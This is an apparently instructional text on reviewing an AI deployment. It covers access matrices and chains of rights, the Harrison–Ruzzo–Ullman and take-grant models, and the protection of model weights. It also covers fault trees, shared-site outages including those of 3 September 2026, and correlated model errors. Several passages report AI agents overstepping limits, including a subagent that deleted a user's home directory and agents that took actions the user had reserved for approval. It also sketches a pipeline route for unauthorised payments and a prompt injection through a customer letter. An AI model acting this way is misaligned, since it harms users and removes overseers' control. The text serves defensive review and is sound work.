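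Separation of duties means splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. The reviewer lists pairs of rights that one person shouldn't hold, such as ordering and approving a payment, or doing something and deleting the record of it. In the insurer's matrix, nobody has a right to approve payments, and the clerk's right to order them has no upper limit. Either a clerk can pay out any amount alone, or the payment service has an approval step that the matrix omits. The reviewer also has to combine all the rows that belong to one person, because an engineer with an ordinary login and an administrator login can hold both rights in a pair even if neither row contains both.

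The build pipeline does hold such a pair, because it can release new code and delete the log. A pipeline acts on instructions, so the reviewer should ask who decides what it does.

### Following chains of rights

The engineer's row has a single entry, write access to the repository. Suppose the engineer, or someone who has stolen the engineer's password, adds a few lines of code that order 200 payments of €500 to a private bank account. The pipeline reads the new code and deploys it. The service runs the code under the agent account, and the payment service accepts each order because none exceeds €500. Because there is no daily limit, all 200 payments go through, for a total of €100,000.

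The engineer may also be able to remove the evidence. Build pipelines usually run scripts that engineers keep in the same repository as the code. If the insurer's pipeline works this way, the engineer can add a step that deletes the audit log, and the pipeline will run that step with its own access rights.

No cell in the matrix changes during any of this, and every program uses only rights that it already has. A reviewer who reads the matrix one cell at a time won't see the problem. To find it, the reviewer treats the matrix as a graph and works out what each person can reach:

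1. Write down the rights in the person's own row.
2. Look for any right that lets the person decide what some program does.
3. Add that program's rights to the person's list.
4. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new.

The engineer can write to the repository and therefore controls the pipeline, which can deploy the service and delete the log. Control of the service then gives the engineer the agent account's rights to read the claims database, add log entries and order payments. The engineer's row started with an entry in one column and now has entries in all five. The clerk's row doesn't change. Software can run this search on thousands of accounts because it has to follow each right only once for each starting person.

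The reviewer's judgement matters most in the second step. Someone who writes code that a program will run clearly has control over that program. Someone who edits a claims record has some influence over a clerk, who may order a payment because of a false entry but can also notice the error. Nearly everyone will seem able to reach everything if the reviewer counts every such influence, but the engineer's chain disappears from the results if the reviewer counts none. A sensible middle course is to count any text or code that a program acts on without a person checking it. Under this rule, a customer's letter gives the customer control over the original claims agent.

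### Two changes that break the chain

The insurer can break the chain to the payment service by requiring a second person to approve every change to the code before the pipeline can read it. In the matrix, the engineer's right changes from "write" to "propose", and a new row gives a code reviewer the right to "approve". The repository has to enforce the rule. The chain remains if the engineer can approve their own changes or switch the rule off in the repository's settings.

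The insurer should also remove the pipeline's right to delete the audit log. Code approval makes a malicious script less likely to get through, but it doesn't help if an attacker takes over the pipeline directly or two engineers collude. Without that right, neither the pipeline nor anyone controlling it can erase existing entries.

With both changes in place, an engineer acting alone cannot order payments or delete the log. However, urgent repairs have to wait for approval from a second person who understands the code. A small insurer with one ML engineer may have to hire an outside reviewer.

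A daily limit doesn't break the chain, although the insurer should have one. If the limit is €5,000, the engineer's code can still take €100,000, but it needs twenty days, which gives somebody a better chance of noticing.

The log has another weakness that the matrix shows less directly. The agent account writes the entries, so altered code in the agent service could order a payment without recording it. The insurer can catch this if the payment service keeps its own record and someone outside the engineering team compares it with the log.

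### Can a program find every leak?

The search above treats the cells as fixed, but in a working company they change constantly as people grant rights, create accounts and move between teams. A more demanding check would look for any sequence of permitted changes that could give the engineer the right to order payments.

In Harrison and colleagues' model of this problem, a system has a fixed set of commands for changing the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a list of simple operations that enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command can let a file's owner share it with a friend by entering "read" into *P*[friend, file] if "own" is in *P*[owner, file]. A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands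 leaks that right.

They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps them in order.
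- The symbol in a tape cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject at the machine's current position.
- Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that tests for the old symbol and state and replaces them with new ones. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every machine, whether it will reach its final state. An algorithm that always detected leaks could make that prediction, so it cannot exist.

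Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that no algorithm can answer the narrower question reviewers usually have, which is whether a particular subject can get a particular right over a particular object.

Harrison and colleagues pointed out that the result rules out a single method for all systems, but that somebody may still be able to settle the question for a particular system. They proved that an algorithm exists for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they called such systems "not terribly realistic". An algorithm also exists when commands can't create anything new, but it may be very slow.

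The insurer could probably get an answer. Suppose its rules can only add rights and can't create accounts. The matrix has 20 cells and six kinds of right, so it can hold at most 120 entries. A program can apply every rule until no new entry appears, which takes at most 120 additions.

Harrison and colleagues also suggested removing trusted subjects from the matrix before running the test. An owner who can share a file can always leak it, so a test that includes the owner will always fail. For the insurer, this means leaving out the administrator of the identity provider, who can grant any right to anyone, and examining that person's powers separately.

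### The take-grant model

Other researchers restricted the rules so that a program could always find the answer. The best-known result is the take-grant model, which represents the matrix as a graph with an arrow for each set of rights. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) sets out the model's four rules. A subject with the "take" right over an entity can acquire any right that entity holds. A subject with the "grant" right over an entity can give it any right the subject holds. A subject can also create subjects and objects, and remove rights.

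Under these rules, someone can obtain a right only if someone else already holds it and a suitable chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects them. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though the rules allow unlimited new accounts.

If the insurer's engineer also administers the build pipeline and can issue login keys for its account, the engineer in effect has a "take" right over the pipeline. The pipeline can delete the audit log, so the engineer can acquire that right too, which adds an entry to the engineer's row. Bishop also shows that when two subjects cooperate, rights can pass along a "take" or "grant" arrow in either direction. A reviewer who follows the arrows only forwards could therefore miss a route open to two colluding employees.

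The repository chain is different because it transfers no rights. Take-grant covers such cases with extra rules for the flow of information. If one subject can write to an object and another can read it, information can pass from the writer to the reader, as it can from the engineer to the pipeline through the repository. A subject that can read one thing and write to another can carry information between them, as the pipeline does when it reads the repository and deploys the service. Bishop assumes in the model that information has flowed wherever it could. The rules concern secrets, but here the information is code that the service will run, so the same path gives the engineer control over payments.

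The model's simplicity limits its use. A real rule such as "the engineer may deploy code after a colleague approves it" doesn't fit any of the four, so the reviewer has to leave it out or extend the model. A doctoral thesis from Purdue University, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, applied an extended version to an existing computer system and concluded that the model can help find security flaws in real systems.

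### Who can copy a model's weights?

For a company that trains its own models, such as model provider A, the weights file is one of the most important columns in the matrix.

RAND (2024) examined how such companies could prevent theft of their most advanced models, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but someone who has copied the weights could run a model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words), with no restrictions or monitoring. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers this harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers need to know it and one of them could leave with it memorized.

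A reviewer of provider A's matrix should check that it separates the right to use the model from the right to copy the file containing its weights. Thousands of customers and employees send requests to the model without needing to read its weights. RAND found that most uses don't require flexible read access to the full weights, so a company can put the file behind a copy-resistant interface, a program that does the permitted work without giving out the file. If the matrix lists only "access", the reviewer can't tell whether a researcher may send requests to the model or copy its weights.

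The reviewer should then follow the chains, as with the insurer. The program that answers requests has to load the weights. If an engineer can change that program's code without approval, they can make it send the weights elsewhere, even though the matrix gives them no right to read the weights. Size offers some protection, since the most advanced models take up terabytes and an unusually large transfer is easier to notice. But the matrix doesn't show whether anyone is monitoring transfers.

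The rows the matrix needs also depend on where the company keeps the weights. In its later guide to AI security, RAND distinguishes publishing the weights, running them on the company's own premises and running them in a cloud. If they run in a cloud, the reviewer should look for rows for the cloud supplier's administrators, who may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights. If the company has published the weights, it has no reason to guard its own copies against theft, but it still has to control who may replace them, because a replacement could change how the model behaves for every customer.

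### Agents that use other people's rights

An access matrix shows different things depending on whether an agent works under its own account or under the login of the person it is helping.

If the insurer lets the claims agent use the clerk's login, the agent gets all of the clerk's rights. It can then order payments of any size, because the €500 limit applies only to the agent account. The log also records the agent's payments as the clerk's. The matrix has no row for the agent, so a reviewer could read it without realising that an agent exists.

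If the agent has its own account, the limit applies and the log is clearer. But people can then use the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, like the customer whose letter asked for a neighbour's claims.

A common remedy is to limit the agent to rights that both it and the person it is acting for hold. This works when the agent helps a clerk, but an agent handling a customer's letter would be unable to do anything, because customers have no rights in the matrix. The insurer therefore needs a specific rule for letters, such as the one that restricts the redesigned agent to the sender's own claims and bank account. If the documents contain no such rule, that is a gap.

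*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". It also recommends that a separate program, which the agent can't disable, check each action that has an outside effect. A reviewer can look for that program in the architecture document, then check in the access matrix that neither the agent account nor the pipeline can change it.

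### What a right allows and what the user asked for

An access matrix lists an agent's standing permissions, which may allow actions the user never authorised for a particular task. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which someone asked an OpenAI coding agent to clean up one project folder. A subagent, a second agent given part of the work, deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the incident to an agent running with access to the entire file system. An access matrix drawn up beforehand would have shown that this agent had more access than the task required.

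Xu and colleagues tested how often something like this happens without an attacker. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one task, the agent is asked to check and prepare pending payments to suppliers without issuing any. The agents have tools for both the work and the reserved actions, so the access matrix would permit both.

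A single agent took reserved actions in at most 1% of tasks. When a supervising agent passed the work to others, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three. The deeper arrangements finished 4.6 percentage points more of the tasks. They also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment can't show that depth alone caused the increase in reserved actions. Networks of agents without a supervisor stayed below 1%, but they finished fewer tasks. An instruction such as "prepare only" can get lost as one agent rewrites the task for the next, but this does no harm if the last agent in the chain has no right to issue payments.

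*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents exceeded what the user had authorised 19.2% of the time across 6,864 runs of 286 tasks with four models. Ordinary pressures in the task caused more of these violations than malicious instructions did. The tasks deliberately put agents under pressure, so the figure doesn't predict how often agents overstep in normal use. The results do suggest that a reviewer shouldn't accept an unnecessary access right just because no attacker can reach the agent.

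Designers who need to leave the rights in place can add a check while the system runs. Xu and colleagues compared two such checks. The first compared every action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions for every set of models they tested, but lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 points overall. The second passed a list of permissions from agent to agent, and each agent could only narrow the list. This blocked so much necessary work that the completion rate fell by up to 36.3 points.

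Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, had more success with permissions and budgets that narrow along the chain. His system also compares each request with earlier actions to catch harmful combinations. It reduced completed work by 8.6 or 13.9 points, depending on the setting. He used different tasks from Xu and colleagues, so the results don't show which approach is better. Pan and colleagues recommend checking against the original authorisation, but they base this on the MasDrift experiment, so their recommendation adds no independent evidence.

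Checking each action correctly can still miss a problem that arises only from several actions together. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a proof by Pandey and colleagues that some such violations cannot be detected by any monitor that watches only one part of the system and never raises a false alarm.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the insurer's. Several customer service agents each pay compensation to the same customer. Each payment is within the paying agent's limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap. In the paper's simulated company, five service roles deal with the customer in turn, and only the combined record of payments shows whether the total is within the cap.

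The insurer should therefore put its missing daily limit in the payment service, the one place that receives every order. The limit should apply to each claimant's total payments from all agents and clerks. If it were added to the agent account's row instead, a second agent with its own account would have its own allowance, and the same claimant could collect from both. The matrix has no cell for a limit across accounts, because each cell concerns one subject and one object, so the reviewer has to look for it in the payment service's documents.

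## How are single points of failure found in a dependency list?

The insurer's agent may have all the permissions it needs and still be unable to work if one of the services it relies on breaks down. A dependency list names those services but seldom shows which ones the agent can work without. To find out, reviewers turn the list into a graph of what depends on what, then convert the graph into a fault tree, which shows the combinations of breakdowns that cause a particular failure. The graph can also include people and credentials, such as the engineer with write access to the repository.

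### From a list to a graph

In a dependency graph, each item on the list is a point, with arrows to everything it needs to work. The insurer's agent has arrows to the model gateway, the identity provider and the claims database. The gateway has arrows to model providers A and B. The reviewer also marks whether an item needs all of its dependencies, as the agent does, or only one, as the gateway does. A plain list of the five names doesn't show this difference, so the reviewer usually has to get it from the architecture document or an engineer.

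The reviewer then asks what each of those items depends on. Suppose provider A's security documents state that it runs its models on rented computers at a site called X, and provider B's annual report mentions the same site. The reviewer draws an arrow from each provider to X, which shows that the insurer's two suppliers share a dependency.

The reviewer will see that A and B share a building only after recognising that the two documents describe the same place. If A's documents use the landlord's name and B's report uses the name of the town, the graph will show the building as two points and won't show that A and B share it. Checking for these duplicates is tedious, but it's where a graph is most likely to improve on a list.

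At some level, the documents no longer list what components depend on. The reviewer should mark those points "unknown", because a point with no arrows looks like a component that needs nothing, and every real component needs at least electricity.

In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) sort an AI system's possible failures into eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom, through system software, models and data, to agents at the top. They expect faults to spread upwards more often than downwards, since the upper layers can't work without the lower ones, and they recommend mapping the dependencies between layers. Their chapter sets out research problems and doesn't measure how often faults spread. The layers help explain why a company like the insurer has trouble seeing X, since the insurer's own documents cover the top few layers and X is near the bottom.

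### From a graph to a fault tree

A fault tree starts with one failure and works back to its causes, so the reviewer has to define that failure precisely. In this tree, the failure is that the agent cannot assess a claim because a service it calls is down. The tree leaves out the email service because the agent can assess a claim without sending an email. A tree for "the agent cannot pay a claim" would include the payment service. Neither tree covers an agent that is running but assesses the claim wrongly.

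The causes in a fault tree meet at gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough to produce the failure above it, while at an AND gate all of them have to occur together. The reviewer converts the dependency graph into a fault tree by reversing its logic. If a component needs *all* of several things, losing any one of them stops it, so their failures meet at an OR gate. If it needs only *one* of several things, it stops when they are all gone, so their failures meet at an AND gate.

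The insurer's tree has an OR gate at the top with four causes: the gateway is down, the identity provider is down, the claims database is down, or both providers are unavailable. An AND gate joins the two providers. Each provider also has an OR gate, because either a fault inside the company or the loss of site X will make it unavailable. Site X therefore appears twice, once under each provider.

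### Computing the minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of components that, if they all fail, cause the failure at the top of the tree. It is minimal if the failure no longer follows when any one member keeps working. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

To find the sets, the reviewer starts at the top and keeps replacing each failure with its causes. Alternative causes go into separate rows, and causes that must occur together stay in the same row:

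1. The top failure gives four rows: {gateway}, {identity provider}, {claims database} and {A unavailable, B unavailable}.
2. Provider A is unavailable because of its own fault or because X is down, so the last row becomes {A's fault, B unavailable} and {X, B unavailable}.
3. Replacing "B unavailable" in the same way gives {A's fault, B's fault}, {A's fault, X}, {X, B's fault} and {X, X}.
4. {X, X} is simply {X}. Since X is enough by itself, the reviewer deletes {A's fault, X} and {X, B's fault}.

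Five minimal cut sets remain: {gateway}, {identity provider}, {claims database}, {X} and {A's fault, B's fault}. Engineers write the same calculation as algebra, with + for "or" and multiplication for "and":

(A + X)(B + X) = AB + AX + XB + XX = AB + X

If the diagram omits X, a reviewer gets only {A, B} for the providers and reports three single points of failure instead of four.

If the gateway could choose among ten providers, each with ten possible causes of failure, the expansion would produce ten billion rows before any deletions. Software can limit the number by discarding a row once it contains more than, say, three different basic faults, because further expansion never removes a fault. Someone who wants only the single points of failure can skip the expansion and check whether each basic fault, on its own, would cause the failure at the top of the tree. The insurer's tree has six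 basic faults, so this takes six checks.

### What a shared site does to the numbers

Minimal cut sets show which failures can stop the agent, and assigning probabilities to those failures shows how much each set matters. A component's unavailability is the share of time it is down, so 0.001 means nearly nine hours a year. Suppose the unavailability is 0.001 for the gateway, 0.0005 for the identity provider, 0.001 for the claims database, 0.005 for each provider's own faults and 0.001 for X.

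A reviewer who doesn't know about X may still have good records of each provider's past outages. Those records include the times when X was down, so each provider appears to be unavailable for about 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006 of the time. The reviewer assumes that the two fail independently and multiplies:

0.006 × 0.006 = 0.000036, or about 19 minutes a year

A reviewer who knows about X counts the time when X is down, then adds the time when X is working but both providers have faults of their own:

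0.001 + 0.999 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.001025, or about 9 hours a year

| | Diagram without X | Diagram with X |
|---|---|---|
| Single points of failure | 3 | 4 |
| Both providers unavailable | 0.000036 (19 minutes a year) | 0.001025 (9 hours a year) |
| Agent cannot assess a claim | about 0.0025 (22 hours a year) | about 0.0035 (31 hours a year) |

The pair's real figure is about 28 times worse than the diagram implies. Both reviewers have the right record for each provider, but the mistake is in the multiplication, which is valid only for independent failures. Engineers call the loss of X a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason.

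The last row shows that the insurer loses as many hours to the gateway alone as it does to X. Installing a second gateway would save almost as much time as replacing provider B with a company that doesn't use X. The insurer knows it has only one gateway, because the diagram shows it. But it believes it has already paid for protection against losing a provider, so it sees no reason to spend more on that.

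The annual average also doesn't show how the hours are distributed. Nine hours a year could mean one bad working day every year or four days in a row once a decade. Letters can wait overnight, so the insurer may barely notice one bad day a year, but four days in a row could make it miss deadlines it owes its customers.

Real figures are harder to obtain than these invented ones, because a single outage can be reported with different durations. OpenAI had trouble with ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex on the morning of 3 September 2026. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a monitoring company's copy of the status entry, gives a duration of 1 hour 57 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the routing error OpenAI gave as the cause lasted 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time. A reviewer could defend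 either figure, although the first is more than three times the second and neither measures what share of users lost service.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

OpenAI wasn't the only company with trouble that morning. Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok also went down, and the three outages overlapped. (Some reports still call SpaceXAI by its earlier name, xAI.)

| Company | Approximate times (Pacific) | The company's explanation |
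|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:25 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI | 6:30 to 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| OpenAI | 7:43 to 9:55, with the routing error fixed at 8:17 | A routing error |

A shared site like X was an obvious possible cause, because Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's and Anthropic rents computing power from the group of companies that runs Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the rent for that data centre at $1.25 billion a month. When SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users for the Memphis outage, it added, "We'd also like to apologize to our impacted compute partners," but didn't name them. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reproduces the post. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) dates the start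 of Anthropic's status entry to 6:26 and lists three affected models, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Memphis caused Claude's outage. Anthropic referred only to infrastructure, and Engadget noted that it hadn't said whether the problem was related to SpaceXAI's data centre. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft. Losing one site therefore wouldn't necessarily stop its models. The article also reports that the lease covers "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1. If that's accurate, Grok probably runs on other machines, and a fault that stopped them may or may not have affected Anthropic's.

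OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, which sends requests to the wrong place, and didn't connect it with Memphis. ITPro reports speculation on social media that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. That would be a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, rather than a common cause. ChatGPT did fail more than an hour after the others, which fits a cascade, but nobody has published evidence that the extra users caused it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally, so a fault at one of those four is a less likely explanation.

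The day after the incident, Xinhua wrote that public information had not confirmed a common cause. OpenAI has since marked its status entry "Write-up published". A reviewer adding the incident to a fault tree should start from that write-up instead of the early press reports.

The overlap harmed customers with two providers, whatever its cause. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' timelines and calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That figure runs from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Anthropic's recovery and counts OpenAI as affected throughout, although OpenAI fixed the routing error after 34 minutes and then recorded a further period of errors. When Claude failed, a company with Grok as its backup would have lost that too almost immediately, while one with ChatGPT would have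 had a little over an hour of cover. Duke University's IT office, which supports services from both OpenAI and Anthropic, reported the OpenAI problem first in its notices for the day (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026) and added Claude at 8:29 Pacific time, about two hours after Claude's errors began.

The insurer's reviewer can't determine what happened in Memphis but can still estimate the risk. If the reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that providers A and B share a site like X, the pair's expected unavailability is 0.3 × 0.001025 + 0.7 × 0.000036, which is about 0.00033, or nearly three hours a year. That is about nine times the figure from the diagram, so even an unconfirmed shared site belongs in the report.

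### Auditing suppliers that keep their dependencies private

The insurer could ask both providers where they run their models. Providers may refuse, since the answer would reveal commercial arrangements and help attackers choose a target. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that if the causes of overlapping failures are unclear, businesses can't judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely the failures are to recur.

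*Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes INDaaS, a system that audits redundancy before anything fails. It collects data on network, hardware and software dependencies, builds a graph much like the insurer's, and looks for small groups of components, elsewhere called cut sets, whose failure would defeat the redundancy. INDaaS can compute these groups exactly, which is slow for large systems, or it can repeatedly simulate random component failures and record which combinations bring the service down, which is faster but can miss some groups.

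For companies that won't share their lists, INDaaS uses a cryptographic method called private set intersection cardinality. Each company scrambles its list, and the method counts the items that the lists have in common without revealing what they are. The auditor can then compare possible pairs of suppliers and choose the pair with the least overlap.

Counting shared components can mislead the insurer. Suppose provider A depends on 40 components, provider B depends on 50, and they share only site X. The overlap is just 1 item out of 89, or about 1%, but losing site X stops both providers. The insurer would do better to ask each provider a narrower question that doesn't require a list, such as whether it can keep serving the insurer's requests after losing any single site, and to put the answer in the contract.

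INDaaS also gets its data from programs that inspect machines. A reviewer working from documents alone sees only what the suppliers wrote down, which is likely to leave out the lower layers where systems share dependencies.

Services from the same company can also share a dependency. OpenAI describes another incident in which a configuration update was incompatible with an internal service that supports authentication, causing errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the platform that other companies' software uses. If the insurer planned for clerks to use ChatGPT whenever its agent couldn't reach OpenAI's models, both routes would fail in an incident like this, even though they would look separate on a diagram.

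### When the backup exists but doesn't take over

The calculation so far assumes that the gateway switches to provider B whenever provider A fails, but this switch, called failover, can also fail.

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news reports and companies' own accounts to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. The researchers wanted to know why highly redundant services still went down. They concluded that spare components aren't enough to remove a single point of failure. The service also has to detect the failure, its failover code has to work, and the backup has to work when it's needed. Their sources favour large outages at well-known services, and the services studied didn't include AI companies like today's.

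OpenAI's incidents of July 2026 follow a similar pattern. OpenAI (2026) reports that a routing change on 14 July concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on a small part of the available capacity, which overloaded. For about 40 minutes, many requests didn't reach the rest of the capacity.

The outage of 23 July, which began at 7:44 a.m., lasted longer. An infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended routine work to more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI (2026) reports that its engineers began moving traffic away from the region about an hour after the outage began. The provider undid the change and services started to recover. Then the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic switched on in additional regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic, and full recovery took until 2:26 p.m. Architects don't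 usually draw either the maintenance system or the traffic protection on a diagram. OpenAI's planned improvements include covering more regions and testing recovery from the loss of a region more often.

The reviewer should add failure of the switch to the insurer's fault tree as a basic fault. This creates a new minimal cut set, {A's fault, switch fails}. If the gateway fails to switch one time in five, that set has a probability of 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, the same as the probability of losing X. Cascades need a similar correction. If one in ten of provider A's outages sends enough customers to provider B to overload it, the insurer loses both providers for another 0.0005 of the time, or more than four hours a year.

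The documents can show some reasons why a switch from provider A to provider B would fail. The contract with B may allow 100 requests a minute when the agent normally sends A 500. The access matrix may not list a credential that lets the gateway log in to B. The agent's standing instructions may rely on a feature that only A offers. Each of these facts is in a different document, so it helps for one person to read them all.

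Ticong recommends that a team temporarily remove its main model from the workflow and check whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. A reviewer who has only documents can't run this test but can ask for a record of the last one, including its date, duration and any problems. If there is no record, the reviewer should calculate the results twice, once with provider B and once without.

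### Which dependencies need a fallback most?

A large company may have hundreds of dependencies in its graph and can't rehearse a replacement for each one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts the AI components with a criticality-substitutability matrix. The paper was written for British financial firms, which have to keep disruption to their important services within set limits. The matrix places each component by how badly its failure would hurt an important service and by what the firm could do if it were unavailable.

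Shelby sorts components into three classes. A component is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or provider with an acceptable amount of time and effort. It is *degradable* if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as manual work or fixed rules. It is *irreducible* if the firm has no workable alternative.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | What the firm should do |
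|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurances from the provider, plan an exit, tell the board, try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and check that critical services don't come to depend on it |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Use ordinary monitoring |

A component's tier can change even if nobody changes the component itself. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm's customer service assistant is in Tier 2 because contact centre staff can take over its work. If the firm then shrinks the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1, although no document about the assistant has changed. In another example, a machine-learning model that monitors a firm's payments is in Tier 1 because the firm discarded the fixed rules that the model replaced.

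Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when the firm has documented it but no longer has the people or skills to use it. The insurer's documents might state that clerks will assess claims by hand if the agent stops. Suppose the agent handles 600 letters a day, and the department has kept two clerks who can each handle 40. They can deal with urgent cases, but 520 letters will be waiting at the end of the first day. Whether that counts as a fallback depends on how long letters can wait. The reviewer should compare the staff list with the volume of work before accepting the plan.

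His method also has the firm add up everything it uses from one provider, because several minor uses can amount to a major dependency. (When many firms depend on the same few providers, a whole industry shares the risk.) That step wouldn't be enough for the insurer, which would assess providers A and B separately. Each would look substitutable because of the other, and neither assessment would include site X. The reviewer needs to find the cut sets first, and should then classify X as well as the companies that use it.

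Shelby describes the matrix as a qualitative instrument, and his three examples are invented. He hasn't shown that two reviewers would put the same component in the same tier. The matrix is still useful for deciding which fallbacks to question first, mainly because the reviewer has to ask whether a fallback has staff.

### Are two different models a real backup?

Shelby points out that AI components often keep running when they fail. A model whose performance has declined, perhaps because its provider changed it, still answers on time and in the right format, so ordinary monitoring doesn't detect the problem. The insurer's fault tree covers only services that are down, so it doesn't include this failure.

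Provider B can therefore be a good backup during an outage but a poor check on provider A's mistakes. If A is offline, it matters little whether B's model makes the same mistakes as A's, as long as it's good enough to do the job. But the insurer may also want B as a second opinion, so that both models assess each claim and a clerk looks at any they disagree on. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

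Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so engineers can't multiply their reliabilities as if the agents failed independently. Using models from two different companies seems to help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

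Comparisons like these need some care, because two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions simply by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of similarity that accounts for this, and found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. Both papers predate the current models and rely mostly on standard tests. They give a reason to doubt that two models are independent, but can't provide a figure for insurance claims.

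For a rough estimate, suppose the insurer's two models, A and B, each misjudge 5% of claims. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of claims, and if a third of those shared errors matched, about 0.08% of claims would get past the comparison with an error. But if B is also wrong on 40% of the claims A gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2% of claims pass with an undetected error. For 20,000 claims a year, that is 240 undetected errors instead of about 17. The 40% is an assumption, and the insurer could replace it with a measured figure by running both models on old claims that experienced staff have settled.

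Some shared errors come from the models' inputs rather than from how the companies trained them. Both models receive the same letter, claims record and standing instructions. If the record contains the wrong policy limit, both will probably apply it. If a letter contains a prompt injection, the gateway may pass the letter to B after A has refused it or failed to answer, which gives the attacker a second try. The reviewer can find these common causes by looking on the data-flow diagram for everything that reaches both models.

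An ordinary program may be a better second check than another language model. It can compare the amount claimed with the policy limit, and the date of the loss with the dates of cover. It can't assess whether a customer's story is plausible, but it never reads the customer's letter, so it can't misread it as both models might. The program needs its own copy of the policy terms, because a wrong entry in a record it shares with the models would cause errors in all three.

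## What do inventories of software, models and suppliers reveal?

The insurer's fault tree shows the model gateway as one component, but a real gateway contains dozens or hundreds of smaller packages, mostly written by people the insurer has never dealt with. A weakness in any of them can become a weakness in the gateway. An inventory lets the insurer check the packages against lists of known weaknesses. Similarly, financial supervisors collect firms' lists of suppliers to find the companies that many firms across a sector depend on.

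### What a software bill of materials records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the components in software or an AI system. Suppose the insurer built its gateway on LiteLLM, free software that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. The gateway's bill of materials would list LiteLLM, the packages LiteLLM needs, the packages those packages need, and so on.

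The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from about a dozen other countries agreed on what such an inventory should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lists 17 fields. Nine describe the inventory itself, including who made it, when and with which tool. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer and licence, an identifier for looking it up in databases, the components it depends on, and a hash with the method used to compute it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file almost certainly changes the hash.

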